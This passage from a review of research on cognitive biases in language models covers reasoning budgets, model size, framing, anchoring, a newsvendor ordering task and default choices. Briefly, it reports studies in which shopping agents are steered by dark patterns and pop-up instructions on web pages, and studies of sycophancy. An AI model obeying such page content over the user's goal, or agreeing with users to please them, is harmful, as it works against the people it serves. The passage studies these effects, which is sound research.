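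Asking for more reasoning has a similar problem. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many tokens the models actually used:

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

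Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 made no difference to GPT-5.1, because the service converted all three limits into the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned at length even with a limit of zero. Researchers who report only the requested setting could therefore conclude that reasoning has no effect when the amount of reasoning never changed.

### Do other experiments agree?

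In Kraishan's text scenarios, more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The study covered anchoring, framing, loss aversion and three other biases, and compared each reasoning model with a version that did not reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.03 larger with reasoning. The 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.07, so if reasoning reduced the average shift at all, the reduction was probably small. No model's average shift reliably shrank as it used more reasoning tokens.

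But a large shift in this study is not always a mistake. Loss aversion had the average score furthest from zero, in the opposite direction to people's. Kraishan notes that a model maximising expected payoff would produce this pattern. So if reasoning helped a model calculate payoffs, its measured bias could increase as its choices improved.

The evidence on individual biases is mixed. Reasoning models chose more consistently between gambles with stated payoffs, but not when they gave advice about odds of success or failure. In price negotiations, Takenami and colleagues found that a reasoning model was less anchored, while Kraishan found that anchoring persisted at every level of reasoning. Agents improved most consistently in how they handled defaults. In the basket game, too, GPT-5 accepted defaults less often as it reasoned more.

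Experiments on social pressure help explain why reasoning strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label, a social cue, in the grocery shop. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that saw a majority give a wrong answer went along with it 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned first. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning reduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view, but can also mask it. A model can often discover by reasoning that a majority's answer is wrong, but nothing in the shop contradicted the satisfaction label.

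A similar distinction appears in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026). On questions about medical triage, switching reasoning on reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the reduction was 5% to 26%. Worked examples in the prompt, however, became more influential. Based on the models' reasoning text, the paper suggests that the models discounted social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. This fits the evidence account better than a simple division between automatic and reflective cues, because a model also has to read and consider a user's stated preference.

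The results for whole websites conflict. In the CAVEAT marketplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the combined steering much better at high reasoning effort than at low. But *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports that larger models and more reasoning made agents more vulnerable to dark patterns, which are page designs meant to deceive users or manipulate them into acting against their own goals.

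*DECEPTICON* has 700 tasks, 600 of them on generated websites. On those sites, the dark patterns worked on the six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. The agents completed at least 98.7% of the same tasks without the dark patterns, so they did not fail because they lacked basic browsing skill. The gap with people was much smaller for "sneaking", which includes hidden fees and preselected extras. Sneaking worked on people 55% of the time and on the agents 50% to 86% of the time.

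The kind of manipulation may explain some of the disagreement with CAVEAT. Many of the dark patterns in *DECEPTICON* obstruct the agent, for example with pop-ups or extra steps, and these succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Cuvin and colleagues think a strong tendency to follow instructions is a likely cause. If an agent takes a pop-up's instruction as part of its task, more reasoning could help it follow the instruction rather than question it. The agents in *DECEPTICON* also used older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

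### Directing the reasoning

What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In CAVEAT's largest shop, high reasoning effort was enough to protect GPT-5.6 Sol only when the model also had to write down the user's goal and check its decision against that goal.

Kraishan tried a much simpler instruction, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Restating a number does not require the model to check whether it is relevant.

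For the coffee machine, a more useful check would require the agent, before paying, to list each preselected item with its price and the part of the user's request that justifies it. The agent would then need a reason to keep the protection plan, which it could otherwise buy without considering it.

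## Do larger and newer models show smaller biases?

Larger and newer models don't always show smaller biases. They usually do better on questions that have a right answer, such as estimating a probability. On questions about attitudes to risk or delay, larger models from 2023 and 2024 answered more like people than smaller ones did, but more recent models don't seem to have continued that trend.

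### Size, release date and training

One model can be more capable than another because it has more parameters, is newer, or has had more training in reasoning. These differences often occur together. A newer model may also have a different architecture and be trained on more text and different human ratings.

It is therefore hard to separate the effects of size and newness by comparing commercial models. GPT-4 is newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but unofficial estimates also make it larger, with over 1 trillion parameters against 175 billion. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published its size. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the grocery experiment, two of the three "larger" models were also newer versions than the smaller models from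 the same company.

Open models make it easier to compare the effects of size and generation separately. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B have similar architectures and training data, so they differ mainly in size. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues gave sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve models and collected 100 answers to each question. The models were a large recent one, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as judgments of probability.

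One preference question tests for framing effects. In the first version, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the certain option leaves the model with $1,500 and the gamble leaves it with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second.

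One of the belief questions tests the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss of a fair coin. The question has a right answer, unlike a choice between gambles, which depends on taste.

The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or neither. This table shows how many questions each large model answered mostly in a rational or a human-like way, counting only clear majorities:

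| Model | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Smaller and older models looked different. Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly human-like answers to three preference questions, and Claude 2 to only one. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Flash was mostly rational on five questions and Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across all four families, the estimated changes in percentage points were:

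| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older to newer | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Smaller to larger | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

These estimates rest on less evidence than the thousands of answers suggest, because models often gave the same kind of answer all 100 times they were asked a question. With six preference questions and four model families, if one model switches completely on one question, the average moves by about 4 points. The first row also doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size, because only the two Llama models had the same number of parameters.

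The scoring also favours cautious models. On the $1,000 and $2,000 question, a model counted as rational only if it chose the certain option both times. Gambling both times would have been just as consistent, but it counted as neither rational nor human-like.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the human framing pattern in every run, while Llama 3 70B never did. On the anchoring question, however, Llama 3 70B did worst. It was never rational, while Claude 3 Opus was rational 43% of the time and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were rational every time. But that question asks for a factual percentage, and a model that has memorized the figure doesn't need the anchor.

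### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also tested beliefs with a forecasting task. Models saw a chart of past values of x, generated by this rule:

x now = μ + ρ × previous x + random shock

Here μ is a constant, set to 0, and ρ measures how much of each value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. The smaller models expected too much to carry over, as people do, while the larger ones came close to the true ρ. However, the larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them more about the rule also made their next-step forecasts worse.

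A second task tested preferences by showing models a stock's price chart and asking how much to invest. People tend to invest more when the days that stand out on the chart had good returns. The smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in that case, and so did their larger versions on the main measure, though the tendency was weaker. Only Claude 3 Opus tended to invest more, as people do. These results only partly support the conclusion by Bini's team that larger models were more human-like on this task too.

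### Why would the trends differ?

Bini's team suggests that larger and more advanced models rely more on training with human ratings, which could teach them human preferences. Meanwhile, more data and computing power could help them answer questions about beliefs correctly.

The first explanation needs more support. All twelve models had some training on human ratings, so the explanation holds only if the amount or kind of that training matters. Other evidence is mixed. Loss aversion depended on the tuning data in the experiment that swapped instruction datasets, but Shapira and colleagues think tuning pushes models towards textbook-rational answers.

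Memorization is another possible explanation. The questions come from well-known papers, which give the right answers to the belief questions and report what most people chose in the preference questions. A larger model that has memorized more of this literature could answer the belief questions more accurately and the preference questions more like humans do.

### Telling a model to be rational

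The researchers also tried to reduce the biases by telling each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying the value of each possible level of final wealth by its probability and adding the results. The instruction raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs, although the increase for beliefs was only weakly significant. Telling models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points.

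More detailed advice did not help. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not clearly improve on the simple instruction on three questions about gains, losses and probabilities. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29 points.

Bini's team attributes the result to information overload. But the summary also described how people usually choose, so the models may have imitated that description. Imitation is plausible because gpt-oss-120B showed the human framing pattern only when the prompt named the effect. Testing a summary of equal length on an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations.

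The effect of debiasing instructions also varies by bias. Across three models in *CogBias*, they raised accuracy by 6.6 points on framing questions but lowered it by 21 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to rewards that come soon.

### Did the trends continue?

The twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so the two trends describe older models. Chen and colleagues found a similar split between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an earlier study, but those models are from the same period.

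Later studies show little sign that models' preferences kept becoming more human-like. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli, 2026) found that GPT-4 models matched people's choices and biases better than GPT-5 did, but it asked models to predict human decisions rather than make their own. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly choose the gamble with the highest expected payoff. In Kraishan's tests of newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, framing effects and loss aversion tended to depart from the human pattern.

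The improvement in beliefs has more support. Jhang cites research by Zhu and Griffiths (2024) in which larger models gave more consistent probability judgments. For example, a consistent model that gives rain a 30% chance should give no rain a 70% chance. The low anchoring scores for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Jhang's own tests fit this trend.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

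### Forty-five models, eight biases

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, provide a much broader comparison. They wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, created 25 versions of each, and collected nearly 2.9 million answers from 45 models. Their score is:

Resistance = 1 − (biased answers / all answers)

This score differs from susceptibility because the questions have no matched versions without the cue. One framing example offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. A model that chooses the second may have preferred the positive wording or failed to compare the figures. Irrelevant answers count as resistance, which could inflate weak models' scores. On anchoring, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 65%, while the 12-billion-parameter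 version scored 61%.

Knipper and colleagues tested ordinary Qwen2.5 models and reasoning models of the same sizes. DeepSeek had made the reasoning models by training Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. These are their resistance scores:

| Parameters | Anchoring, ordinary | Anchoring, reasoning | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 49% | 13% | 36% |
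| 7 billion | 58% | 61% | 36% | 69% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 69% | 37% | 83% |
| 32 billion | 72% | 73% | 60% | 87% |

Larger ordinary models did better on both biases, though the gains were uneven. An even larger 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored higher on anchoring, at 76%, but lower on framing, at 56%. Reasoning training greatly improved the framing scores but hardly changed the anchoring scores. The two largest sizes give the fairest test of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built the smaller reasoning models from versions of Qwen already specialised in mathematics.

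Across the 45 models, size explained about 2% of the variation in anchoring scores and 12% in framing scores. Reasoning training explained 22% of the variation in framing scores and almost none in anchoring scores.

In the surgeon example, converting 11% mortality into 89% survival shows which choice is better, which may be why reasoning helped with framing. Reasoning did not help in the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where there was little to calculate.

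Later releases scored higher in some cases. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70% on framing, up from 59% for Llama 3.1 70B, but about the same on anchoring (65% and 66%). From Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the score rose from 32% to 68% on framing and from 68% to 81% on anchoring. Google has not published the sizes of the Gemini models, so an increase in size may have contributed to these gains.

Knipper's team says that the benefits of size diminish above 32 billion parameters, but it also reports that 56% of the average improvement came between 0.5 and 32 billion, a 64-fold increase. The largest open model in the study has 72 billion parameters, just over twice as many. If the other 44% came from that last step, the gain per doubling did not diminish above 32 billion. The headline figure is also unclear, because the abstract says that larger size can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, while the conclusion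 says that it can reduce susceptibility by up to 39.5%.

More detailed prompts helped a little with the biases most relevant to choice architecture. From the least to the most detailed prompt, average resistance rose from 61% to 64% for anchoring and from 47% to 55% for framing. Resistance to overattribution (blaming people's character for behaviour their situation might explain) fell from 67% to 54%. Some of the detailed prompts also asked for objective and accurate answers, so the gains may not come from the detail itself.

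The results for order effects are similar. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that all the models in one open family favoured the first answer in a list, but that the larger ones did so less.

### The newsvendor problem

The strongest claim that more capable models are more biased comes from a study of stock ordering. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B a standard problem. A seller must order goods before knowing the demand, and unsold goods are worth nothing. The best order satisfies:

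P(demand ≤ order) = (price − cost) / price

In the main version, the price was 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If each unit costs 3 francs, the seller should order enough to meet demand 75% of the time, or about 225 units. If each costs 9 francs, the figure is 25%, or about 75 units. People usually order too close to the average demand of 150, possibly because they anchor on it. These are the average orders over 15 rounds, alongside results from an earlier human experiment:

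| | Order at a cost of 3 | Order at a cost of 9 | Response to the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | +150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | +43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | +7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | +7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

All three models did worse than people overall, because they barely adjusted their orders to the cost or adjusted them in the wrong direction. At a cost of 9 francs, an order of 175 would lose about 87 francs per round on average, while people's order of 134 would make about 43.

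The models also reacted strongly to recent demand, even though each round's demand was random. After their largest errors in this version, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their next order towards the latest demand 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 was the most irrational of the three models, though they consider it the most sophisticated, and they call this a "paradox of intelligence." Their averages do not show that GPT-4 was the most irrational. Averaged across the two costs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each missed the best order by about 71 units, while LLaMA-8B missed it by 80. Under the two other demand patterns tested, LLaMA-8B was also at least as far off as GPT-4 on average.

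GPT-4 wasn't the worst model after the researchers supplied the formula, either. With demand between 901 and 1,200 units and a cost of 3 francs, the best order was 1,125 units. GPT-4 missed it by 13, GPT-4o by 1 and LLaMA-8B by 123. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right answer and then changed it to "manage risk", but an error of 13 units would reduce expected profit by about 0.04%.

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 in several conditions, but it was also the newer model, so the result could equally support the claim that newer models make better decisions. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the models' architecture, but GPT-4o was almost perfect with the formula, so much of its earlier error probably came from not using the right method.

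Chen Zhi, a co-author of the study, says that biases persist in newer models, though not always for the same reasons. CUHK Business School's article about the study, *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, reports this comment but gives no figures for those models.

### Which biases shrink?

The table brings together the more informative comparisons. The years are those in which developers released the models:

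| Bias | What increased | Models compared | Effect on the bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Size, and sometimes release date | Three pairs, 2025–2026 | Weaker | Halimeh's team |
| Default | Release date, size and reasoning | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, 2022–2025 | Weaker, but not in GPT-5 Mini | Cherep's team |
| Framing | Size | Qwen2.5, 2024 | Weaker, unevenly | Knipper and colleagues |
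| Framing | Release date | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B, 2024 | Weaker | Knipper and colleagues |
| Framing | Reasoning training | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's versions, 2024–2025 | Much weaker | Knipper and colleagues |
| Anchoring | Size | Qwen2.5, 2024 | Weaker | Knipper and colleagues |
| Anchoring | Release date | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B, 2024 | Little change | Knipper and colleagues |
| Anchoring | Reasoning training | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's versions, 2024–2025 | Little change | Knipper and colleagues |
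| Preferences, six questions | Size or release date | Four families, 2022–2024 | More human-like | Bini and colleagues |
| Beliefs, ten questions | Size or release date | Four families, 2022–2024 | More rational | Bini and colleagues |
| Scarcity | Probably size | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, 2024 | Little change | Buecheler's team |

Other experiments qualify or conflict with some of these rows. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in reasoning models, but only slightly less than in GPT-4o. The larger GPT-5.6 models were better at resisting combined steering on manipulative web pages, but *DECEPTICON* found larger models more vulnerable to such pages.

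Status quo bias shows no clear trend. Jhang notes that the models tested by Malberg and colleagues preferred change on average, while those in a 2023 study by Horton and colleagues preferred the status quo. The prompts in such studies often mix status quo labels with prefilled answers and implied recommendations, so the results are hard to compare. The table omits urgency because these experiments do not isolate how its effect changes with capability.

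### Does less bias mean better decisions?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should try to remove cognitive biases. In their commentary, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, which reports no new experiments, they argue that biases can be useful shortcuts. For example, a doctor might describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to that wording may choose well. Whether a shortcut works depends on the situation, so someone has to decide which outcomes count as good.

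They also argue that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car biased towards inaction would hit the three, but making it turn also requires a moral judgment.

This objection is stronger for some biases than for others. Correcting a preference for inaction requires a view about when to act. But researchers can test whether rewording the same facts changes a model's advice without deciding which advice is best, since a model would pass if it always recommended an operation or always advised against it. If the wording carries no information, it's hard to see why two patients with the same condition should get different advice.

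Still, Dentella and colleagues are right that a low bias score is not enough. In the newsvendor task, for example, when the cost was 9 francs, LLaMA-8B came closer to the best order than GPT-4 did, but only because it ordered roughly 150 units whatever the cost.

The same can happen with defaults. Suppose one of two coffee machines clearly suits the user better. Agent A buys it 95% of the time when nothing is preselected and 85% of the time when the worse machine is preselected. Agent B chooses at random, so it buys the better machine 50% of the time in both cases. Agent A's susceptibility is 10 points and agent B's is zero, but the user is much better off with agent A.
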